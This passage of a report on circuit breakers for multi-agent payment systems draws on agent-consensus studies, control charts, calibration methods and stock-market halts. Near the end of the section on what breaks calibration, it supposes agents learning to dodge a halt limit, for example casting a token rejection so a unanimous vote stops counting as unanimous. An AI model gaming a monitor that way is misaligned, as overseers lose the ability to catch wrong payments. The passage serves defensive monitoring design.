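A test that takes more computation is to challenge the agents' shared answer and see whether they keep it. Wang and colleagues did this for each unanimous answer. The model first wrote search queries designed to find evidence against the answer. The system then retrieved up to eight documents, gave them to all eight answering copies of the model, and told the copies to re-examine the answer but change it only if the evidence justified it. The keep rate is the fraction of the eight copies that kept the original answer.

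Across the three main test sets, the challenge overturned 14.0–26.5% of wrong majorities and only 3.3–5.5% of correct ones. Control tests on MedQA indicate that the content of the documents caused the difference. The sceptical instruction without documents overturned nothing, and irrelevant documents overturned 1.0% of wrong answers. Relevant counter-evidence with a neutral instruction overturned 12.0% of wrong answers and 3.6% of correct ones, nearly the same rates as the full challenge.

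The challenge overturned wrong answers at a much higher rate than correct ones, but correct answers were much more common. On MedQA, it overturned about 14 of the 100 wrong answers and 27 of the 646 correct ones. A breaker that tripped whenever the majority changed would have halted 41 answers, about a third of them wrong, and missed 86 errors. That is more selective than halting every unanimous answer, but still far from reliable. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answers much more readily, overturning 54.2% of wrong majorities and up to 28.3% of correct ones, so the baseline has to be measured on the model in use.

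Combining the keep rate with mutual support raised the AUROC for unanimous MedQA answers to 0.685. Adding the probability that the model assigned to its own text raised it to 0.730. Using only the keep rate and mutual support, the researchers could release 55% of the unanimous answers and withhold the rest. Of the released answers, 9.0% were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all unanimous answers. The challenge took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for producing the original answers.

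For a payment, a similar challenge might involve looking for reasons not to pay in sources such as earlier invoices and the history of changes to the supplier's record. This could expose the altered record if the fraudster had left the history intact. If the search reached only the altered record, the agents would still agree.

Another way to disturb an agreement is to change where the agents start. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, ran groups of agents that rated claims from 0 to 100, assigned them different starting opinions, and compared each group's final average with its initial average. The analysis models the result as

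final average = (1 − k) × initial average + k × p

where p is the rating that the model gives when asked alone and k is the strength of its pull. If k is near 0, the agents are averaging the opinions they started with. If k is near 1, they end up at the model's own view wherever they began, so the discussion has contributed little. Repeating the test from different starting points gives a line with slope 1 − k.

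On debatable topics such as remote work, groups running on any of the four models in the main test mostly settled near the average of their starting ratings. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups running on Claude Opus 4.8 fell by an average of 46 points, to the model's own rating near zero, and the slope was −0.07. Groups running on Gemini-3.5-Flash barely moved from their assigned starting average. Yang calls averaging genuine consensus and the model's pull an artefact, but a breaker cannot treat averaging as safe and the pull as unsafe, because on the flat Earth claim the pull corrected the groups and averaging preserved the error. The test helps to identify where agreement came from, but someone still has to check whether the agreed answer is right.

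Yang also measured how far an agent moves when a neighbour's stated opinion changes, with 0 meaning no movement and 1 meaning full adoption. Five leading models ranged from 0.15 to 0.43. These values did not predict how groups behaved in free-text discussions. DeepSeek-v4-pro followed a single neighbour most, yet its groups stayed divided, while groups of the two least responsive models converged. Influence measured in a matching group setting predicted the final spread of opinion much better, with a correlation of −0.70 across 16 models. A company would therefore need to test its agents in the same groups and with the same kinds of messages that they use in practice. The groups in these experiments had only six to ten members.

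Individual votes can also be tested for influence from other agents. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Huang and colleagues that reconstructs who read whose messages and tests whether each agent would have voted the same way without them. Votes that would have changed count for less, which gives an effective number of votes for that decision. In the forged-email case, the five switched votes would carry little weight, but the eight votes based on the altered record would keep their full weight, because no agent needed a message from another to make the mistake.

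### Reading the agents' internal state

The most demanding measure tests for disagreement that the agents do not express. *Silent Dissent* used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, which requires identifying Spain before answering Madrid. Scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. When the agent began its second answer, the researchers converted the agent's activations into a ranking of words and checked whether the original intermediate step, here Spain, was in the top 100.

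Among Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in, the original step was 85 percentage points more likely than an unrelated control to appear in the top 100. The difference was 22 to 24 points for two other models and only 3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Hiding the agent's own earlier answer raised the difference for Llama to 25 points. The agents may therefore have been recomputing the step from the question.

A low reading is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator ordered the agents to give a particular answer whatever they believed, the original step almost disappeared from the readings of three of the models, even though agents can obey an order without changing their view. The readings also did not improve decisions in open debate. For all four models, in the first round after the agents had read one another's answers, the most common stated answer was at least as accurate as the most common answer inferred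 from activations. The method also needs access to activations, which companies that use a model through an outside provider usually lack.

### From answers to actions

Vote share, entropy, kappa, changes of leader and minority persistence can be calculated for any set of votes, including votes to approve a payment. But they first require a definition of what counts as the same action. Two agents might both vote to pay an invoice but intend to send different amounts or use different accounts. Lin and colleagues recommend estimating uncertainty about whether to use a tool separately from uncertainty about the details passed to it. For payments, the monitor would measure agreement on the amount and account as well as on approval.

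Agents can also agree on an action because they have all misread the same information. Agents that operate a computer through screenshots may all choose the right button for the wrong supplier. Lin and colleagues distinguish between identifying the correct item on the screen and choosing the correct action, and note that a record of final success or failure cannot show which of the two went wrong. Programming is easier to check in this respect, because a system can run the code and test the result.

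*Phantom Consensus* comes closest of the experiments described here to testing decisions about action, because its agents choose whether to proceed, block or defer. But its cases are written scenarios, and the choices are never carried out. *Unanimously Wrong* tested mutual support and the counter-evidence challenge only on multiple-choice medical questions, with models of about 8 billion parameters. Yang's test used opinion ratings, and *Silent Dissent* used simple facts that the models could already state correctly. A company applying the repeated tests to payments would have to run them before the money leaves, because a changed answer cannot stop a transfer that has already gone through.

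## How is the threshold for a halt set?

The threshold for a halt depends on how often a group normally agrees, because it has to separate normal agreement from unusual agreement. A rule might halt any action on which at least 95% of the agents agree. In a group of eight, seven matching votes are only 87.5%, so the rule would halt an action only when all eight agree. If the eight payment agents are normally unanimous on 60% of payments, that means 120 halts a day. In a group that is unanimous once a month, the same rule would halt one action a month, and each halt might deserve attention.

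A standard cut-off can raise many false alarms when samples are small. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tests methods that compare each day's data with a reference set and raise an alarm if the two differ. One of them, the population stability index, compares histograms, usually with an industry cut-off of 0.2. Singh drew 30 days of data from the reference set itself, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days, because small samples differ a lot by chance. With 200 records a day, it raised an alarm on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 on none.

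### Building a baseline

A baseline is a record of how a measure behaves while the system is working acceptably. To build one, the company would choose a period of past payments, have people check enough of them to confirm that the agents were mostly right, and calculate the measure's average and spread. It would fix these values before monitoring starts. Hospitals set baselines in a similar way. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) used births from 2001 to 2004 to calculate how often newborns scored poorly on a standard health check, then monitored births in 2005 against those rates. They charted first-time mothers separately.

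Easy and hard payments need separate baselines for the same reason. Suppose three quarters of payments are routine repeat orders, on which the agents are unanimous 75% of the time. The rest involve new suppliers or changed bank details, and the agents are unanimous on only 15% of them, so the overall rate is 60%. If routine orders rise to 90% of payments in a busy month, the overall rate rises to 69%, although the agents treat each kind of payment exactly as before. A dangerous change can also have little effect on the overall rate. With the original mix of payments, if unanimity on the hard ones doubles to 30%, the overall rate rises only to about 64%.

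### A limit for blocks of payments

The simplest way to turn a baseline into a limit is the control chart that Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s. It plots each new measurement and raises an alarm if one falls outside

μ ± 3σ

where μ is the baseline average and σ the standard deviation, a measure of spread. For the number of unanimous votes in a block of n payments, with a normal rate of p,

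μ = np and σ = √(np(1 − p))

With blocks of 50 payments and a normal rate of 60%, μ is 30 and σ is 3.46. The upper limit is 40.4, so the alarm sounds at 41 unanimous votes or more.

If nothing has changed, the exact chance of reaching 41 is about 0.00076 per block, or one false alarm about every 330 days at four blocks a day. The *average run length* is the expected number of observations before an alarm. It should be long while the system behaves normally (here about 1,320 blocks) and short once something has changed. If unanimity rises to 80%, each block has about a 44% chance of raising the alarm, and the average run length falls to 2.3 blocks, or just over half a day.

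These are averages, and individual waits vary widely. If false alarms occur once every 330 days on average, there is still about a 24% chance of one in the first 90 days. The chart is also slow to detect smaller changes. If unanimity rises to 70%, each block has only a 4% chance of raising the alarm, so the agents decide an average of 25 blocks, or 1,250 payments, before it sounds.

Charting hard payments separately can help more than tightening the limit. If unanimity on hard payments doubled to 30%, the chart for all payments would take about two months on average to raise an alarm. The company handles about 50 hard payments a day, so it could chart them as one daily block. The three-sigma limit would be 16 unanimous votes, with a false alarm about once in 510 days. After the doubling, the chance of an alarm would be 43% each day, and the average wait would be just over two days.

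An alarm from any of these charts means the agents' behaviour has probably changed, but it does not identify a bad payment. A suitable safe state might be to send every change of bank details to a person until someone finds the cause.

### Charts that use past blocks

A Shewhart chart judges each block alone, so ten slightly high blocks in a row count for no more than one. Two other charts combine the evidence from successive blocks. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) updates a running average with each new measurement x:

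zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁

It starts at z₀ = μ. The weight λ, often 0.2, determines how quickly old measurements fade. The alarm sounds if z leaves the range

μ ± Lσ√( (λ/(2 − λ)) × (1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ) )

where L sets how strict the chart is.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the amounts by which measurements exceed the baseline. For detecting a rise, the formula is

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + (xᵢ − μ)/σ − k)

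The sum C starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero while nothing is wrong. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, recommends setting k to half the shift that the chart is meant to detect. For a given rate of false alarms, this detects a shift of that size soonest on average. A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects a fall, which is useful for groups of agents because debate sometimes lowers agreement and accuracy together.

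Suppose six successive blocks have 35, 33, 37, 36, 34 and 38 unanimous votes. None reaches 41, so the Shewhart chart raises no alarm. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the EWMA reaches 33.2 at the fourth block and passes its limit of 33.1. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the CUSUM values for the six blocks are 0.9, 1.3, 2.8, 4.1, 4.7 and 6.5. The CUSUM therefore raises the alarm at the sixth block, after a day and a half.

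*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares average run lengths for these settings. The figures assume independent measurements that follow a bell curve, with limits on both sides:

| Shift in the average | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1σ | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
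| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM and the EWMA detect a shift of one standard deviation in about a quarter of the time the Shewhart chart takes, with fewer false alarms. In the payment example, a shift of that size is a rise from 60% to about 67%. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so engineers often run it alongside a CUSUM.

The comparison is similar when the change is gradual. *GeomHerd* (2026), a paper on herding among simulated agents, tests the CUSUM and the Shewhart rule on artificial data with a steady upward drift. At matched false-alarm rates, the CUSUM took a median of 28 steps to raise the alarm and the Shewhart rule took 49. The paper presents this only as a sanity check, and the data did not come from agents. A CUSUM can be harder to read, though, which matters if a person has to work out why a breaker tripped. In *Prospective monitoring of imaging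 guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative*, researchers who compared charts for giving feedback to doctors preferred the EWMA because they found it easier to read.

Starting the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero after a reset lets it raise a new alarm sooner if the cause of the last one is still present. This cuts the average wait to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 to 6.35 measurements, while the average wait for a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

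### Adjusting for each case

If there are too few payments of each kind for separate charts, a single CUSUM can weight each vote by how surprising it is. Risk-adjusted CUSUMs do this for surgeons' results, using each patient's expected risk to determine how much the outcome adds to or subtracts from the total. A death after a low-risk operation counts more than a death after a high-risk one because it is stronger evidence of poor care.

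The same method works for unanimous votes. If p is the normal chance of unanimity for that kind of payment, and the chart is meant to detect a doubling of the odds, then

score for a unanimous vote = ln(2/(1 + p))

score for any other vote = −ln(1 + p)

Each score replaces (x − μ)/σ − k in the CUSUM. A unanimous vote adds 0.55 on a hard payment, with p = 0.15, and 0.13 on a routine payment, with p = 0.75. A split vote subtracts 0.14 on the hard payment and 0.56 on the routine one.

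Even with this adjustment, the false-alarm rate can change when the mix of cases changes. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, used records of 6,994 heart operations, with the first two years as the baseline. He calculated false alarms for more than 100,000 hypothetical patient populations and chart designs. In some cases, a change in the patient mix nearly doubled the expected number of false alarms, even though the chart already allowed for each patient's risk. A company whose payments change would therefore need to recalculate h as well as the score for each vote.

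### Judging a single decision

A chart of blocks doesn't help with a single forged email, which changes the count by at most one. To judge individual payments, the breaker needs to score each decision on measures such as the number of switched votes or how well the agreement survives a challenge, and set a limit on that score. The company could halt any payment whose score is more extreme than 99% of past sound payments. This would wrongly halt about 1% of sound payments, but it would not limit how many bad payments go through.

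*Learn-then-Test*, a calibration method, sets a limit on errors among the decisions that a system releases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test. For payments, the procedure would be:

1. Collect past payments for which people have established the right answer. The company must not have used them to design the score.
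2. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among released payments, α, and the acceptable chance that the procedure picks a threshold that breaks this limit, δ.
3. List the candidate thresholds in advance. For each one, count the past payments it would have released, n, and the errors among them, E.
4. Calculate the chance of seeing E errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly α. This is the p-value, and a small one is evidence that the true rate is lower.
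5. Accept the thresholds whose p-value is at most δ divided by the number of candidates. This division, the Bonferroni correction, allows for the extra chances of a lucky result when there are many candidates.
6. Use the accepted threshold that releases the most payments. If none passes, release nothing automatically.

The guarantee is

P(error rate among released decisions ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose α is 5%, δ is 10% and there are ten candidate thresholds, so each p-value must be at most 0.01. A threshold that released 300 past payments, six of them wrong, has a p-value of 0.0066 and passes. With seven errors, the p-value is 0.016 and the threshold fails, although only 2.3% of the released payments were wrong. The company can relax this limit by testing the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. Each p-value then needs to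 be at most 0.10, so the threshold with seven errors would pass if all the stricter ones had passed.

The guarantee holds for any model and any score, though the system releases fewer decisions when the score is poor. In one image-recognition test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set δ at 10%, and a version of the method broke its limits in 10% of 1,000 random splits of the data, as designed. But the guarantee applies to the error rate across released decisions, so it gives no assurance about any particular payment.

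Certifying a low error rate also takes a lot of data. For α = 5% in the example, a threshold needs at least 90 released past payments with no errors. For α = 0.1%, which is more realistic for payments, it needs at least 4,603. People would have to check all of them well enough to find the frauds that nobody had reported.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to the medical answers described earlier and had to calibrate different kinds of agreement separately. When they pooled all MedQA questions, no threshold passed for any target from 5% to 20%. They therefore set one threshold for answers that were unanimous at the start and another for those that became unanimous later, and they withheld every answer on which the agents never agreed. Combining the unanimous answers from two sets of questions also failed, because their error rates differed.

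The researchers could release 55% of the unanimous MedQA answers at a target error rate of 15%. Only 13.4% of all the unanimous answers were wrong, so releasing every one would have met this lenient target, but the calibration sample was too small to prove it. After adding 875 more unanimous questions to the sample, the researchers could release 89% at the same target. At a stricter target of 10%, they could release 22%, of which 6.5% were wrong.

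### What breaks the calibration

All of these methods assume that future cases resemble past ones, and most, including Learn-then-Test, also assume that the cases are independent. Lin and colleagues point out that independence generally fails for agents acting over several steps, because each step builds on the agent's own earlier output. They also found that averaging over all stages of a task hid overconfidence that appeared only late, so early and late steps may need separate baselines.

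Even weak dependence between payments can greatly increase the number of false alarms. Suppose the correlation between any two payments in a block is 0.05, perhaps because several invoices come from one supplier. The variance of the count is then 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, times what it would be if the payments were independent. A limit of 41 would produce a false alarm in roughly one block in 20, or more than one a week instead of about one a year. Estimating σ from the spread of past blocks would correct this, but the wider limits would delay real alarms. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) finds such delays in industrial charts whose successive measurements are correlated.

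A baseline that is too short causes a similar problem. If the company estimated the unanimity rate from a single day's 200 payments, the standard error would be 3.5 percentage points, so a true rate of 65% could easily look like 60%. With the limit at 41, false alarms would then come every 37 days on average instead of every 330. One remedy is to widen the limits until there is a 90% probability of meeting the false-alarm target despite the uncertainty in the baseline. In the textbook's example, with a baseline of 100 observations, this raises the EWMA's L from 2.938 to 3.384. The threshold still needs to be checked on fresh data. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026), a threshold chosen to give an average of 200,000 rounds between false alarms gave 153,625 on new simulated data.

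A model update can make the whole baseline obsolete. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM detected 6 of 18 deteriorating conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A second rule detected 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations. These tests covered only a decline that the researchers had scheduled. In conversations whose history accumulated naturally, the decline started at the first turn, so the supposedly normal period already contained the fault. After an update, the company could run the new agents on old payments with known answers and rebuild the baseline before letting them pay anyone. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing medical risk models, tested three CUSUM limits in 48 runs, and none detected the change in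 every run. The paper recommends no default limit, because the right one depends on a false-alarm rate chosen in advance and calibration on the population in use.

Charting more measures produces more false alarms. If the company charted ten measures for each of five kinds of payment, it would have 50 charts. With four blocks a day for each chart and a 0.00076 chance of a false alarm per block, it would get a false alarm about every seven days, assuming the charts were independent. Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate among the 50 charts would restore the original rate, but each chart would be slower to detect a real change. Singh reports this trade-off in his experiments, although his detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without the correction.

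A rolling baseline, which the company recalculates from recent data, can hide a slow change. Suppose unanimity rises by half a percentage point a week and the company resets the baseline every week. After 40 weeks, the rate has risen from 60% to 80%, but the Shewhart chart has raised only about one alarm, hardly more than if nothing had changed. With the original baseline, nearly half of all blocks would now raise an alarm.

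Never updating the original baseline also causes problems, because harmless changes in the business then trigger repeated alarms. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* tests a compromise in which the monitor updates its baseline only after checks on actual outcomes indicate that risk is still acceptable. After a harmless change, the monitor kept sending nearly every case for checking without the update, but eventually sent fewer than 1% with it. In the cases tested, the update did not change the alarms for harmful changes.

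Thresholds that adjust themselves have the same weakness as a rolling baseline. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes a CUSUM test for groups of agents and adjusts its limit to hold false alarms at a chosen long-run rate. That calculation assumes the agents' behavior has not changed. If the agents began to agree wrongly and often, the frequent alarms would gradually raise the limit until the alarms stopped.

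Agents may also adapt to the limit, even without intending to evade it. If developers retrain the agents on records that count every halt as a failure, training favours whatever avoids halts. For example, one agent might learn to reject routinely, turning an 8–0 vote into 7–1, which still authorises the payment but no longer counts as unanimous. A forger who knew the limit could also try to stay just inside it, as traders can with published price limits. The company can hide the limit from the agents and look for scores that cluster just below it. It can also have people check a random sample of released payments. These checks can reveal errors that the measure misses and provide recent, independently judged cases for the next calibration.

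## What have trading halts shown?

US stock exchanges have used automatic halts since 1988, far longer than any breaker for agents has been in use, and for a similar purpose. In a falling market, traders may be selling because they have bad news about companies or only because others are selling, and a halt gives them time to find out which. Some halts worked as planned, while regulators later judged others unnecessary. In some crashes, the breaker never tripped.

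### Halting the whole market

The US market-wide breaker measures how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts trading in all shares for at least 15 minutes, a fall of 13% does so again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) adds that the 7% and 13% levels apply only between 9:30 am and 3:25 pm and that each can trip only once a day. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, made these rules permanent in its order *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022).

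The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote at the SEC's request, traces the breaker to 19 October 1987. On that day the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. An official inquiry argued that chaos and failing systems had halted trading anyway, and that planned halts would be better. The exchanges have changed the thresholds three times since then:

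| Adopted | Falls that trip the breaker | What prompted the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points in the Dow (then 12% and 19%) | The 1987 crash |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points (then about 5.4% and 8.5%) | Rising share prices had cut the old limits to about 4% and 6% |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow | Two halts in October 1997 that seemed unnecessary |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% of the S&P 500 | A crash in May 2010 that stopped just short of 10% |

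The breaker first tripped on 27 October 1997, when the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%. After trading resumed half an hour later, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, reaching the 550-point limit that closed the market for the day. SEC staff later found that the Dow had fallen at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers. They concluded that the thresholds were much too low. Because the exchanges had set the limits in points, the breaker had become more sensitive as share prices rose, without anyone intending it. A payment breaker that tripped at 150 unanimous votes a day would also become more sensitive as the company's business grew.

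The breaker did not trip again until March 2020, when fears about Covid-19 set it off on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each time, the 7% level halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The index fell further after each halt, to lows between 8.0% and 12.2% below the previous close, but never reached the 13% level. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It based this mainly on the fact that quoted prices became less volatile after trading resumed.

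This evidence is fairly weak. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening. The first 15 minutes are typically a volatile part of the day, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility*, a staff study of an earlier crash, so prices would probably have steadied somewhat anyway. The working group concluded that volatility after the halts was about the same as in January, but its detailed analysis found this mainly for exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange). Ordinary shares settled at the higher level typical of that spring. The group's members, the exchanges and an industry regulator, were also reviewing their own rules, with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

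The halts took longer to reach other markets. CME, a Chicago exchange for futures (contracts to buy or sell later at a price agreed now), halted trading by hand after its staff heard the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts before trading stopped. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts. The payment company could not count on reversing transfers in this way.

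### Halting a single share

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell by about 9% and rebounded within minutes. The market-wide breaker, then set at 10%, did not trip, but a shorter halt may have helped to end the fall. At about 2:45 pm, after a rapid 5% drop, CME's software paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. Regulators found in their joint report of September 2010 that selling pressure eased during the pause, more buyers came forward, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Five seconds was long enough for automated traders to respond. This is only one case, and the price might have turned without the pause.

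The futures pause did not protect individual shares. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) describes more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled all of these trades.

Exchanges now use *limit up-limit down* bands to halt single shares:

1. A central system averages the share's price over the past five minutes and sets limits above and below this reference price. For shares above $3, the limits are 5% away for large companies and 10% for most others. A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25.
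2. If the lowest offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the highest bid to buy rises to the upper one, the share enters a limit state. Traders then have 15 seconds to accept the order at the limit or withdraw it.
3. If the order is still there after 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes and then reopens with an auction.

The 15-second wait seems to avoid many halts. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states in 2025 but only 10,763 pauses, about one for every nine limit states. Moise and Flaherty found that prices tended to return to within the old limits after a pause, which suggests that a brief shortage of orders caused many of the pauses. But the bands did not clearly improve on the simpler single-share breakers they replaced. Pauses became rarer for shares of large companies and more common for other shares,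 and cancelled trades, a rough measure of obvious errors, did not fall overall.

The limits also depend on the time of day. In August 2026, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved temporary bands for overnight trading. According to the National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026), the bands will generally be set 20% from recent prices when two exchanges start trading through the night on 6 December 2026. Fewer people trade overnight, so prices can jump further by chance, and daytime limits would probably cause more false halts. Hard payments need a separate baseline for much the same reason.

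### The morning of 24 August 2015

Halting trading in a single share can cause problems for anything whose price depends on it. On 24 August 2015, after heavy selling around the world, the price bands caused 1,278 halts in 471 securities, compared with 43 halts on an average day in 2025. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, an average of more than three each. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

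Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many of the underlying shares had not started trading. By 9:35, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, partly because its opening process involved people as well as computers. This left traders unsure what the funds were worth and unable to offset the risk of buying them. Many withdrew, fund prices plunged, and the bands triggered halts. Each halt then made related securities harder to price. Late openings cannot explain everything, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung sharply even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on time.

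Some halts achieved little. ICI, the trade body for investment funds, noted that some halts came within a minute of a security opening or reopening. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes a complaint that five-minute halts were too short for the underlying markets to settle, so trading in some funds was soon halted again.

The late openings also affected the market-wide breaker. The official S&P 500 index used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York, so it showed a fall of only 5.2%. At current prices, the shares held by the largest fund that tracks the index had lost 8%. Because of the old data, the breaker did not trip, although the market had fallen by more than the 7% that should trigger a halt. It is less clear whether a halt would have helped, since the fund was back above its opening price by 9:40. A payment monitor could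 make the same mistake if it counted agents that had not yet voted as still holding their previous view.

### The magnet effect

On 4 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker based on an index of 300 large shares. A 5% fall halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both limits tripped on the first day, with only a few minutes of trading between them. Both tripped again on 7 January, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

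Many observers blamed the *magnet effect*, in which traders are thought to rush to act before the price reaches a limit and so push it towards that limit. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in a 1994 paper, *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. Someone who plans to sell in the afternoon may sell in the morning instead if a halt could prevent the later sale. If enough traders do this, prices move more and are more likely to reach the limit.

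*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, describes another way this can happen. According to MIT Sloan, the paper compares a model of a market with a breaker to the same market without one. In the model, optimistic investors borrow money to buy shares from pessimistic ones. A halt would leave the optimists with debts and falling shares that they could not sell, so they reduce their borrowing before the price reaches the threshold, which is a sensible response rather than panic. The price then moves towards what the pessimists are willing to pay. The breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile and raises the chance of a halt, especially when the price is already close to the threshold.

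Other models give more favourable results for circuit breakers. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy cites 1991 work by Greenwald and Stein in which traders have different information, so a halt can give buyers time to learn that the price has fallen too far.

The evidence from real markets is mixed. China's experience fits the theory, but Chinese shares fell by about 5% again on 11 January 2016, with no breaker in force, so the breaker was not the only cause of the falls. In March 2020, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, US prices appeared to fall faster as they approached the 7% threshold. That is suggestive, but a sample of only the days when the market reached a threshold will naturally show prices falling quickly just before. A proper test would compare those days with similar falls that had no threshold nearby.

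WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts rather than rushing to trade. The MWCB Working Group also rejected the magnet effect at 7% and 13%, noting that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. But the magnet effect would only make a halt more likely near a threshold, so two near misses cannot disprove it. The group drew no conclusion about 20%, where a halt would last for the rest of the day, because it had no data.

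The design of the breaker probably affects the strength of the magnet effect. In both China's breaker and the 1997 US breaker, the limits were close together and the second one closed the market for the day. After the first halt, prices could fall only a little further before the market closed, so traders had a strong reason to sell while they could. The SEC's study of the 1997 halts suggested that this may have added to the selling. The present US levels are at least six percentage points apart, and the first two lead only to short halts.

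### A switch inside each firm

Market-wide breakers do little about a single firm whose software goes wrong. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old, unused program, which the new system accidentally switched on. It kept sending orders because it could not detect that earlier ones had already gone through. While handling 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 shares. The market as a whole barely moved, so the market-wide breaker did not trip.

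Knight had some parts of a circuit breaker, but they were not connected. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, yet no automatic control stopped trading when the account passed it. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold without owning. Before the market opened, its computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the firm had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made things worse by activating the old program on those servers too. A tested way to stop all orders would have let them look for the fault without losing more money.

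A US market access rule that the SEC adopted in 2010 already applied to Knight. It requires brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange, and to block any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule does not specifically require a kill switch. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

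EU rules that took effect in 2018 go further. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders immediately, on every exchange it uses, and to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order. It must also limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. Once the algorithm reaches the limit, it switches off automatically and stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds of a problem. The rules therefore require a kill switch and something close to the circuit breaker described in this report, although theirs responds to repetition, not to agreement among traders.

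### From traders to agents

In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund advised regulators and exchanges to consider whether AI-driven trading calls for new or modified circuit breakers. The recommendation was about markets, and it came with no test of a circuit breaker on AI agents.

Several features of trading halts would still be useful for groups of agents, including graded steps. The payment company could start by holding one invoice for a few minutes while software looks for a second source, and widen the halt only if the problem spreads. In a market, a 15-second wait gives other traders a chance to place orders, but agents would gain nothing from waiting if they only reread the same forged email.

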